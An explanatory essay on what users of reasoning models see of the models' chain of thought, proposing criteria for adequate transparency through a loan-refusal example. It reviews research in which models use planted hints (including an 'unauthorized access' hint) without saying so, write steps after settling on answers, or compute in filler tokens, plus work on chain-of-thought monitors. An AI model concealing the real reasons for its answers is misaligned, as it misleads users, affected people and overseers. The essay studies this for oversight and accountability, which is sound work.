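# How much transparency users of reasoning AI systems need, and what standard could define it

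## What do users of reasoning models see today?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate working before answering. The full text of this working is the model's raw reasoning, which researchers also call its chain of thought. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all run on reasoning models. The extra text helps most on problems where the first approach often fails, such as a mathematical proof or an obscure bug in a program.

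Most companies that make reasoning models don't show users the raw reasoning. Users see either the answer alone or the answer with a reasoning summary, a shorter text about the raw reasoning that a second model (the summariser) usually writes. How much more users need to see, if anything, matters to anyone who acts on an answer and to people who never use the system, such as a loan applicant whose bank used a reasoning model to assess the application.

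### One request, step by step

*What Is Reasoning*, a software developer's explanation from August 2026, describes raw reasoning as ordinary text that the model has learned to write in a scratchpad before its answer. The model produces a marker that opens the scratchpad, then the working, then another marker that opens the answer, and the company's software sorts the two texts into separate streams. The company could therefore display either stream, and hiding one is a product decision.

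The reasoning text can be untidy and very long. Anthropic warned in *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) that its model's reasoning would sound more detached than its normal replies and would contain some "incorrect, misleading, or half-baked thoughts." OpenAI says the reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per request. Tokens are the words or word fragments that models read and write, and companies bill by them. The text may not be a true account of how the model reached its answer. A model with recurrent depth would leave less text to show, because it loops its internal computation instead of writing out every step.

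Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, gave an example in its November 2026 version. A program asks Claude Opus 5.5 for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, along with a summary of its reasoning. Claude first writes its raw reasoning on Anthropic's servers, and the program never receives this text in readable form.

A different model then summarizes the raw reasoning. In the example, the summary has five short lines: the name of the method (Euclid's algorithm), three divisions that leave remainders of 147, 21 and 0, and the result, 21. When the reasoning is longer, the summary can appear in parts while Claude is still working. Claude does not receive the summary, which serves only to inform the reader and plays no part in producing the answer. A correct answer is therefore not evidence that the summary is good.

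A long string of characters, which Anthropic calls a signature, comes next. It is an encrypted copy of the full raw reasoning. The program cannot read the signature but sends it back unchanged in the next turn of the conversation. Anthropic's servers then decrypt it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. The customer's computers thus store the complete raw reasoning in a form that only Anthropic can read. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for customers who do not want it to store their conversations. According to its mid-2026 guide *Gemini thinking*, Google attaches a signature to every block of reasoning, even where it supplies no summary.

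The answer arrives last. In the example it goes through Euclid's algorithm again, this time as an explanation for the user.

The customer pays for all of the raw reasoning, including what they can't see. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) gives an example in which a program asked the model o4-mini to tell a joke. Of the 148 tokens the model produced, 128 were reasoning. The program had not asked for a summary of the reasoning, so none came back, and a user would have seen only the joke. From the bill, the customer can at least tell that the hidden text exists and how long it was.

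### Four things a company can disclose

A company can disclose the raw reasoning, a reasoning summary, short progress updates, or nothing beyond the answer.

The Chinese company DeepSeek discloses its models' raw reasoning. In one sample from *Thinking Mode*, DeepSeek's English-language guide, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The raw reasoning includes the line "I need to get tomorrow's date first, then call the weather function," and the model then does so. Readers can check each step against what the system did, but they have to read all of the reasoning, which may be very long for a hard problem.

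Summaries are shorter, but not always short. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a program asks a model for the capital of France. The sample summary is four sentences long and includes a thought about mentioning the city's history, art and culture, while the answer is six words long. The summary is written in the first person ("I'm looking at a straightforward question"), as is Google's sample summary for a quadratic equation, which includes a gut feeling about factoring. A reader who did not know that a summariser might have written these texts could easily mistake them for the raw reasoning.

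The summariser may also filter the reasoning as well as shorten it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) explains that in ChatGPT and the company's developer services, a summariser model "reviews and blocks harmful content". Unless the company adds a notice, a reader cannot tell whether the summariser omitted a detail for length or for safety.

Progress updates are newer, and they suit agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by using other software. In 2026, Anthropic began testing a setting that leaves out the summary but shows the brief notes that some of its models write between actions. One sample note reads "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token", followed by the name of the file the model is about to edit. OpenAI has similar messages, which it calls commentary. A supervisor can see from these updates what the system has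 found and what it will do next, but not the alternatives it considered, which are often what a person would want to see when the work goes wrong.

The last option is to show only the answer. Anthropic recommends this setting for products that would not display the reasoning anyway, because the answer starts to appear sooner. The setting does not make the request cheaper.

### Three audiences

These choices affect three groups of people very differently. Everyday users give the system questions or tasks directly, normally in an app. Anthropic's *Using extended thinking*, a help article that dates from the Claude 4 models of 2025, describes what these users see. A timer runs while the model works, and then a "Thinking" section appears above the reply. Clicking it shows a summary. Occasionally the text stops with a message that the rest is unavailable, because Anthropic's safety systems have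 flagged something in the reasoning.

A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work or product, such as a bank or a hospital. It usually reaches the model through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The deployer has more control than the everyday user because its programmers decide whether to request a summary and whether to show it to anyone. However, OpenAI may require an organisation to verify its identity before it can receive summaries from the latest models. A deployer that tries to get around the summary by asking any of six recent Anthropic models to repeat its internal reasoning in the answer may receive a refusal, which the API labels "reasoning_extraction".

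Some deployers run an open-weight model on their own machines instead of using the API. Anyone can download such a model because its developer has published the trained network, and deployers who run it can read everything it writes. OpenAI allows deployers of its open-weight gpt-oss models to study the raw reasoning but tells them not to show it to end users.

An affected person, such as the loan applicant, is someone whose case a deployer decides with the system's help, and who may never use the system. The applicant sees only what the bank passes on, and a bank that uses Claude, Gemini or one of OpenAI's hosted models has no readable copy of the raw reasoning to share. If the bank also keeps the API's default settings, then with most current models it has no summary of the reasoning either.

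### What four companies show

The table shows what the four companies' APIs return when a model reasons. The most recent source for Google is *Berpikir*, the Indonesian edition of its guide for cloud customers, which covers the Gemini 4 models. The most recent source for DeepSeek is *思考模式* ("Thinking mode"), the Chinese original of its guide. All four companies' pages date from November 2026.

| Company | Raw reasoning | Reasoning summary | Default |
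|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No setting returns it | On request | Answer only on newer models; summary on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older ones |
| OpenAI | No, except in its open-weight models | On request, on models that support it | Answer only |
| Google | No | On request | Answer only |
| DeepSeek | Yes, in a field beside the answer | Full text in its place | Raw reasoning and answer |

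Anthropic's row does not show a large change in its defaults. For fourteen of the nineteen models in its guide, including every model of the Claude 5 generation, the field that could carry a summary comes back empty unless the deployer asks for one. Asking takes one extra setting in the request, but the deployer has to know that the setting exists and see a reason to use it. A deployer whose product works well without a summary may never look for the setting.

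Whether Google shows reasoning summaries by default depends on where the customer is working. A program that calls the API has to switch them on. In Agent Studio, the web console where Google's cloud customers try out models, summaries are on by default and appear in a panel called Thoughts. An August 2026 English edition of Google's guide *Thinking* says that users can view "the full thinking process" in Agent Studio, but later describes the panel's contents as a summary. A customer who read only the first passage would think Google discloses more than it does.

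Unlike the others in this group, DeepSeek returns its models' raw reasoning through the API as plain text, and its models reason by default. If a conversation involves tools, the deployer's program must send all of that text back with each later request, or the API rejects the request. The text serves the same purpose as Anthropic's encrypted signature, but the deployer can read it. Reasoning can therefore be carried from one turn to the next without being hidden. Companies that encrypt it do so for other reasons, and the reasons they give include safety and preventing misuse.

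### How the display changed

The amount of reasoning that users see has changed several times in about two years. OpenAI's o1, the first widely used reasoning model, appeared in September 2024 with a summary in place of its raw reasoning. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it told users of its API that they could "view, display, and distill" the raw reasoning (distilling means using one model's output to train another). According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (6 February 2025), OpenAI then began showing free and paid ChatGPT users a fuller account of that model's steps, and a spokesperson told them to expect "more clarity and confidence in its responses". On 24 February Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thought process visible "in raw form", but called this a research preview and said it would weigh the pros and cons again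 for later models. By May 2025 OpenAI was saying that users would see only summaries of the reasoning of its new o3 and o4-mini models. The Claude 4 models, released that month, also returned summaries. As late as October 2025, Anthropic still returned the full text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and invited customers with a rare need for the full Claude 4 reasoning to contact its sales team. Its November 2026 guide offers no setting that returns the raw reasoning, and from Claude Opus 4.7 onward a deployer has to ask even for the summary.

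## What could count as enough transparency?

People who ask for more transparency from reasoning models want different things, which correspond to six criteria. Some want to see everything the model wrote (completeness), while others care more about the real reasons for its answer (faithfulness). A designer may want a text that people can understand (comprehension), and a hospital may want one that helps doctors notice wrong answers (calibrated reliance). Lawyers tend to ask whether a person can challenge the outcome (contestability), and regulators tend to ask whether an expert can check it (accountability). A text can meet some of these criteria and fail the rest.

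### A refused loan

A bank runs an open-weight reasoning model on its own computers to assess loan applications from small businesses, and the model recommends refusing one of them. The applicant's address appears once in the 4,000 words of raw reasoning, where the model copies details from the application form, and is never given as a reason for anything. A summariser writes an 800-word summary that cites only weak cash flow. The bank accepts the recommendation and sends the applicant a one-line reason of "insufficient cash flow". Later, an employee deletes the address from the application and runs the model again, and this time it recommends approval.

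The address was a material factor, meaning that removing or changing it would have changed the answer. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) builds on this idea. A counterfactual explanation tells a person which change in the facts would have led to a different result if all other facts had stayed the same. For example, a lender might tell someone with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough. Nobody has to describe the inside of the model to give this explanation.

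The bank should test more carefully than the employee did. Language models can answer the same request differently on different runs, so the bank should run both versions many times. It should also try other addresses, because deleting the address leaves the form incomplete, which might itself affect the answer. Even then, the test can miss factors that mattered. If the address and the cash flow were each enough for a refusal, removing either one alone would change nothing, and neither would count as material.

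Cash flow may also be a material factor. If the model would have approved a business at the same address with more money coming in, the bank's letter is true but incomplete. The test identifies only what changed the answer, so people still have to judge whether a material factor is a proper one. The address might matter because the premises flood every winter, or because it stands in for the ethnic make-up of the district.

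### Completeness and faithfulness

A display is complete if it shows everything the model wrote. Anyone with both texts can check this by comparing them word for word. In a March 2026 survey of seven companies, *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen as showing raw reasoning in both their apps and their APIs. Supporters of completeness, including many open-weight developers, do not want a company or a second model to decide for them which details matter. The bank's raw reasoning passes this test, but someone who read all 4,000 words would not learn that the address had changed the result.

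Faithfulness is how far the raw reasoning reports what actually produced the answer. The same criterion can apply to a summary or a letter. To test it, an investigator changes one detail, sees whether the answer changes, and checks whether the text gave that detail as a reason. Its supporters are usually researchers who study how models work. The bank's raw reasoning fails because it mentions the address without treating it as a reason.

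*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports real cases of this kind. The researchers gave seven language models pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in one respect. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application suggested they belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The researchers did not count a bare mention of a factor as citing it, but they did count a statement that it was "not a factor". Under that rule, the bank's model could have passed by calling the address irrelevant, even if it relied on it.

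The summariser in the loan example did nothing obviously wrong, because the detail it left out was one that the raw reasoning treated as unimportant. Summary fidelity is how far a summary reports what the raw reasoning says, without additions or important omissions. It may look high here to anyone who compares the two texts, but even an accurate summary cannot give a cause that is missing from the raw reasoning. If the model had written that too many businesses in the district default, the raw reasoning would have been faithful and the summariser would have been at fault for leaving that out.

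Barez, Wu and colleagues set a higher standard in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. The reasoning must disclose all the relevant causes and be sound by standards such as logic or the law, and the conclusion must depend on the stated reasons. They test this dependence by reversing a stated reason. If the bank's model would still refuse the loan after "cash flow is weak" was changed to "cash flow is strong", then cash flow was irrelevant and does not belong in the explanation. Soundness is harder to accept as part of transparency, because a model that refused the loan out of prejudice and disclosed this in its reasoning would fail the standard, even though the applicant would have learned what they needed to know.

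### Faithful or merely plausible?

The bank's summary is convincing because lenders often refuse loans over weak cash flow, and all its figures may be correct. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects how the model reached it. Because the explanation has legal consequences, they say, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. The judge would have been warier of an explanation that made no sense.

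Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, someone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A bank that asks its loan officers to rate the summaries is therefore measuring how plausible they are. To measure faithfulness, it has to experiment on the model, as the employee did by deleting the address.

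Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find some input where it departs from the model's reasoning. They prefer to ask whether explanations are "sufficiently faithful" for a particular task or type of input. The bank might find that its summaries are reliable for businesses deep in debt but much less reliable for borderline applications, where a small influence can change the result. An average score over all applications would hide this difference.

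### Comprehension and calibrated reliance

Comprehension means that the intended reader understands the explanation. Interface designers tend to favour this criterion, and it is part of the case for summaries, which can spare readers excessive detail. *ReFIne* (2025), a proposal for training more trustworthy reasoning models, applies a similar criterion to the reasoning itself, which should start with an outline, link its steps clearly and leave out distracting material. A simple test is to ask readers what reason the text gives and which facts support it. Most applicants would pass after reading the bank's summary, but few would after reading the raw reasoning.

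In a stricter test, people see an application and the explanation and have to predict the model's decision. Readers of the bank's summary would wrongly expect the model to refuse the same business at any address. An unfaithful explanation therefore tends to count against comprehension too. From here on, "comprehension" means only what the simple test measures, which is separate from faithfulness because a reader can perfectly understand a false explanation.

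Calibrated reliance means trusting an answer when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. Its supporters are mostly researchers who study how people work with computers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati measure how often trust is misplaced:

false trust = wrong answers the reader accepted ÷ all answers the reader accepted

A low rate of false trust isn't enough, because a reader could achieve it by rejecting nearly everything. Researchers also have to count how many right answers the reader accepted. *ReFIne* would also help readers by having the model estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

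The bank cannot tell from one loan whether its summaries improve reliance. It would need many cases in which it knew the right answer, and these are hard to collect. It can see whether its borrowers repay, but it never finds out whether the businesses it refused would have repaid.

### Contestability and accountability

Huang and Grote define contestability in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) as giving the person affected by a decision information they can use as a basis for demanding that it be revoked. They distinguish it from recourse, which helps the person get a better decision next time. If the bank had told the applicant how much more cash flow would have been enough, it would have provided recourse, but it would not have helped the applicant show that this refusal was a mistake. Legal scholars and philosophers are the main supporters of contestability,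 and the European Union's data protection law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions.

How much information is enough depends on what the challenge has to achieve. If the applicant learned that the address had mattered, they would have grounds to demand a review, but the bank might reply that businesses in the district do default more often. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, therefore look for three types of evidence that should lead a decision-maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. First, the bank may hold incorrect information about the applicant, such as the address of premises the business has left. Second, it may have overlooked something that would outweigh the rest, such as a large signed contract. Third, other equally well-supported models may disagree about this applicant,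 in which case the refusal depended on which model the bank happened to choose.

They argue that common forms of explanation, including counterfactuals, show only that the model makes errors somewhere among similar cases. This is a strong argument against treating any explanation as enough to let someone contest a decision. A copy of the data the bank used may help an applicant more than an account of the model's reasoning. The raw reasoning could still happen to help, because it repeats the applicant's address and the applicant would notice if it was out of date.

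Accountability means that someone competent, with enough access, can check the system and report what they find. Auditors, regulators and AI governance researchers tend to favour this standard. It is met if such a person could discover the effect of the address. They could do this without reading any reasoning, by changing the addresses in thousands of applications and comparing the results. The raw reasoning would mainly help them decide which changes to test.

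Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, apply this criterion to dangerous behaviour by advanced models. Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman want companies to give qualified outsiders the raw reasoning and details of the model's design, and to report how readable and faithful the reasoning is and how much it helps a monitor catch harmful behaviour. Ordinary users would not have to see the raw reasoning.

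Huang and Grote describe a similar division of labour for automated decisions in general. Experts produce the evidence that a model is reliable, and the public receives assurance that this evidence exists and meets proper standards. Accountability of this kind puts the burden of proof on the developers and the institutions that use the model, whereas contestability puts it on the affected person, who has to find the error. Accountability is less demanding for the applicant, but it concerns the model's overall record. An auditor could correctly report that the bank's model is right about 95% of businesses even if it is wrong about this applicant.

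### How the bank's three texts compare

The table applies the criteria to the raw reasoning, the summary and the one-line reason. The reader is the applicant for comprehension and contestability, a loan officer for calibrated reliance, and an outside auditor for accountability.

| Criterion | Raw reasoning, 4,000 words | Summary, 800 words | One-line reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Passes | Fails | Fails |
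| Faithfulness | Fails: mentions the address, but not as a reason | Fails: omits the address | Fails: omits the address |
| Comprehension | Probably fails | Passes | Passes |
| Calibrated reliance | Unknown without tests on many cases | Unknown; in this case it hides a reason for doubt | Unknown; gives little to judge by |
| Contestability | Partly passes: data to check, but no sign that the address mattered | Partly passes: the applicant can dispute the cash-flow figures | Mostly fails: names an issue but gives no figures |
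| Accountability | Passes only if the auditor can also run the model | Fails on its own | Fails on its own |

None of the three texts is faithful, so publishing a longer one would not solve the bank's main problem. The short sentence "We would have approved this application without the address" could do better, because it reports a material factor that the other texts leave out or bury. The bank could write that sentence only because an employee had experimented on the model.

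### How the criteria conflict

A complete explanation can be hard to understand. The address takes up one line in 4,000 words, and an applicant who reads every word has no reason to stop at it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from credit scoring, in which a rejected applicant receives a list of the 100 most important features when a slightly higher income would have been enough. Shortening the text creates a different risk, because somebody has to choose what stays in. The paper also describes a lender that tells an applicant to raise their income, stay longer in their job and borrow less. This advice is accurate and easy to follow, but the lender deliberately leaves out the most important fact, which is that a man would have got the loan.

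Comprehension can also raise trust without improving judgment. Suppose loan officers review 100 recommendations, half of them right. When they see only the recommendations, they accept 30 right ones and 20 wrong ones. With clear summaries, they feel more confident and accept 40 right ones and 30 wrong ones. They now accept 70 recommendations instead of 50, but they still judge 60 of the 100 correctly, and false trust, the share of accepted recommendations that are wrong, rises from 40% to 43%. These numbers are invented, but *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from an experiment in which summaries raised people's trust without raising their scores.

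Explanations can also help users calibrate their reliance on a system without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly led to its answer, but in fact highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every explanation was false. A hospital that cared only about correct diagnoses might accept such a system, but a person who wanted to know why a bank had refused them could not. Conversely, faithful reasoning can still make it hard for users to find an error, as *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) observes.

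### Enough for whom, and for what?

Many of these disagreements arise because people have different jobs to do. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) argue in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that "explainable" has no agreed meaning because several communities use the word, each with its own concerns. Martens and colleagues add that even one organisation can have conflicting purposes for explanations. Two they list are making people more willing to accept a system and revealing its mistakes. The bank's summary is good for the first purpose but bad for the second, because it makes a doubtful refusal look routine.

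Anyone who claims that a display gives "enough" transparency has to say for whom and for what task. When a bank uses a model to recommend loan decisions, the loan officer has to decide whether to overrule it, perhaps in a few minutes, and needs a warning when a recommendation is fragile. The applicant needs to know the material factors and see the data the bank used. The auditor needs to run the model on many applications and has little use for a polished explanation of a single decision. If the bank could serve only one of them well, it would need moral grounds for its choice as well as evidence about what works.

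How much transparency is enough also depends on the stakes. Martens and colleagues expect much more of explanations in credit scoring or recruitment than in targeted advertising. An everyday user who asks a reasoning model for a dinner recipe may need only the answer, since a bad recipe does little harm and the user will notice when they taste it. If the same user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, they may have no safe way to find out that the answer was wrong.

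## Does the raw reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

Even the full raw reasoning explains an answer only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached that answer. The most common way to test this is to introduce something that influences the answer and check whether it appears in the reasoning.

### The hint experiment

In an example from Anthropic, a researcher asks a model which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity increases the risk of cancer, and the model correctly answers "obesity". The researcher then asks again, adding a hint that the answer is fish. If the model switches to fish, the hint has probably changed its answer and is a material factor. The researcher then checks whether the reasoning includes the hint as a reason for the answer. The reasoning fails the test if it supports fish without mentioning the hint.

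Turpin and colleagues introduced tests of this type in 2023. That year, Lanham and colleagues ran a related test, altering the reasoning itself to see whether the answer changed.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, April 2025) is the source of the most often quoted figures. It tested whether models mention hints placed in their prompts. Some hints were neutral, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured an answer. Others looked improper, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, which gave the answer and left the model to decide whether to use it. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Most of the time,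 a user who read all of the reasoning would not have learned that the hint had changed the answer.

The reasoning that left out the hint was on average much longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so saving space does not explain the omissions. Mentions of the hint also tended to be less frequent on harder questions.

The experiment is artificial. People rarely slip answers into their questions, and a multiple-choice quiz has little in common with a loan assessment. The researchers add that their questions were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning, and that on harder tasks a model might have to write out its real reasons.

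Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. In one example from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025), a model compared the release dates of two films and answered yes 25 times out of 25. When the researchers swapped the films, which should have reversed the answer, it still answered yes 23 times out of 25. Its reasoning supported both answers by giving different release dates for one film, *Puratchikkaaran*, whose real date the model did not know. Each text looks like an ordinary comparison, so a reader would have to see both to suspect that something else had produced the yes.

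Later results vary much more than the two figures from 2025. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, with and without six types of hint, in 41,832 runs. The share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

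Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the admission when they write the answer. Answers also tend to be shorter, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, people using these models would usually have needed to see the raw reasoning to learn about the hint. This is good evidence for showing people the raw reasoning, even though it is an imperfect guide to how the model reached its answer.

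### How the result depends on the judge

Researchers can use different methods to decide whether a text acknowledges a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The first was a keyword search with 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second added a panel of three language models, which voted on the texts that the search had not matched. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The table shows the share of cases that each method counted as faithful.

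| Model | Keyword search | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The choice of method can reverse a ranking. Qwen3.5-27B comes first of the 12 models when the panel votes and seventh when Claude judges, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The methods disagree most on hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with people, where the panel method counted 97.3% of cases as faithful and Claude counted 53.9%. The panel method accepted 883 cases that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted only two that the panel method rejected.

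This is because the methods measure different things. A keyword search finds any mention of the hint, whereas Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on it. The bank's raw reasoning mentions the applicant's address but not as a reason, so it would pass a keyword search for the address but fail with a judge that looked for reasons. The stricter question matters more to the applicant, but it is harder to answer consistently because the judge must work out from the text alone what the answer depended on.

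DeepSeek R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's experiment and about 75% or 95% in Young's, depending on the judge. The prompts and model versions also differed, so the choice of judge may not explain the whole gap. Still, 25% and 39% are not fixed properties of the two models. A company could probably get a better figure by choosing a more lenient judge.

### Does an omission make the reasoning unfaithful?

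Barez and colleagues argue that we should expect omissions, because a network does many calculations in parallel while its reasoning text gives one step after another. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a kind of lookup ("something near 36 plus something near 60") with other features that calculate the sum, and no single line of working describes all of this.

They also point to errors that a model corrects without saying so. In their example, a model calculating the perimeter of a triangle writes that the longest side is 16 cm when it should be 13. A few lines later it uses 13 and gets the right total. Following the written steps would have given a different answer, so something outside the text must have corrected the mistake.

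"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" warns mainly against misplaced trust. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI. The paper supports producing the text, because it helps people check and discuss a model's work, but argues that nobody should accept it as an explanation without further tests, such as changing a stated reason or intervening inside the network.

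METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the best-supported reply in August 2025. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* treats the reasoning as a scratchpad that the model uses, not as a story about its thinking. A model can take in a hint like "the answer is A" in one forward pass (a single run through the network that produces one token), so it does not need to write the hint down. But a hint that takes several steps to work out should leave traces in the reasoning.

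To test this, METR gave three models difficult mathematics questions that they had got wrong in all ten previous attempts, so a right answer after a clue meant that the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements to puzzles. One puzzle was an email exchange in which the model had to work out the length of a piece of pasta that a donkey was eating, then add four. METR collected 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning. Only three of these runs had reasoning that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

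METR's definition of faithfulness was looser than Anthropic's. Suppose the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. METR's definition would count this reasoning as faithful because it shows the steps, even though it gives a false source for them. Under the stricter definition, which requires the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even when the clues were complex.

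METR also gave OpenAI's o3 only the question, the reasoning and the answer, and asked it to detect whether the model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that did not. It did almost as well on clues that the model could use without working anything out, even though the reasoning often did not mention them. One weakness is that METR's prompt may have encouraged the models to mention the clues. METR had to write an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, because they normally ignored most of them.

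These results are more reassuring for an overseer looking for complicated misbehaviour than for the loan applicant, because an address can sway a model without any written reasoning. The detector also had an advantage because an answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a real derivation. A loan refusal that cites weak cash flow looks like any other, so the same kind of detector would probably do much worse at the bank.

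Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. Any text short enough to read has to leave out part of what happened in the network, but it can still be accurate about the rest. With three small models, they first reproduced the usual result, in which at least 80% of cases failed the hint test. They then ran other tests on the failures, including one that replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and about 60% in one, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it did not mention the hint.

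They also asked whether a model that omits the hint on one run would mention it on another. Their measure is the chance that at least one of *k* runs does so:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here *n* is the number of runs in which the answer switched to the hint, *c* is the number of those runs whose reasoning mentions the hint, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If one of four runs mentions the hint, the chance that two runs picked at random include that run is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. With 16 runs and the professor hint, the measure reached nearly 90% for Google's small Gemma 3 model but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. With metadata or visual marks as hints, extra runs made little difference. Selective reporting may therefore explain some omissions but not others, and that explanation doesn't help a user who has seen only one run.

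They also found that a hint can change what the model writes, and that this text can then change the answer without mentioning the hint. At the bank, the address might lead the model to write more pessimistically about cash flow, and that text might then lead it to refuse. The reasoning would have helped to produce the refusal, so it would not be a story made up afterwards, but the applicant would still not learn that the address had mattered.

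The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all reasoning is faithful, and Barez and colleagues do not ask for a record of every internal calculation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, likewise describes monitoring the reasoning as imperfect but promising. The two sides disagree largely about whether to call reasoning that omits a factor unfaithful or incomplete. Under either label, the omission does the same damage to a person who needs to know the material factors.

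### Steps written after the answer

The order of a reasoning trace can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each written step, they converted the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token and recorded the probability of the correct answer. If it was above 30%, they counted the model as having settled on that answer. They then checked whether the text had stated the answer yet.

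The models' internal state and written reasoning agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the model seemed to have already settled on an answer, and the new step barely changed the internal probability. Replacing the text of such steps changed the accuracy of the final answers by only 0.2 percentage points. Agreement depended heavily on the task, ranging from 91.4% for one model on a set of logic problems to 4.4% for another on a set of planning problems.

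The method tracks only the correct answer, so it would miss cases where a model had first settled on a wrong one. A model that keeps writing after it has formed an answer is not necessarily being deceptive. People often have a hunch and then check it, and the checking is useful even when the hunch survives. But readers can't tell which steps mattered. A doctor who sees a model weigh three diagnoses over two pages may think the choice was close, when the model had settled on one of them in the first line.

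### Reasoning that never appears in the text

Models can also do useful work that does not appear in any written reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) told 13 leading models to answer immediately, without written reasoning. In some runs, the researchers put filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about any of them.

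Filler tokens raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on chains of arithmetic, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers, probably because the extra tokens give the network more room to calculate before it answers. In a test on another model, however, the gain remained when researchers prevented the filler tokens from using information from the question, so extra calculation cannot fully explain it. Some models, including GLM-5, did not clearly benefit.

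The experiment shows that text can accompany a better answer without containing any of the reasoning that improved it. It doesn't show that models do most of their reasoning outside the text, because the tasks were artificial and the gains were small compared with what ordinary written reasoning achieves on the same problems.

### Recurrent depth

A design called recurrent depth could move more of a model's computation out of the text. In an ordinary language model, information passes through the layers of the network once for each token. The model then takes its own text as input to produce the next token, which is why the written reasoning can serve as a scratchpad. With recurrent depth, a block of layers processes its own output several times before the model writes anything. These loops produce numbers, which people cannot read as they would a sentence.

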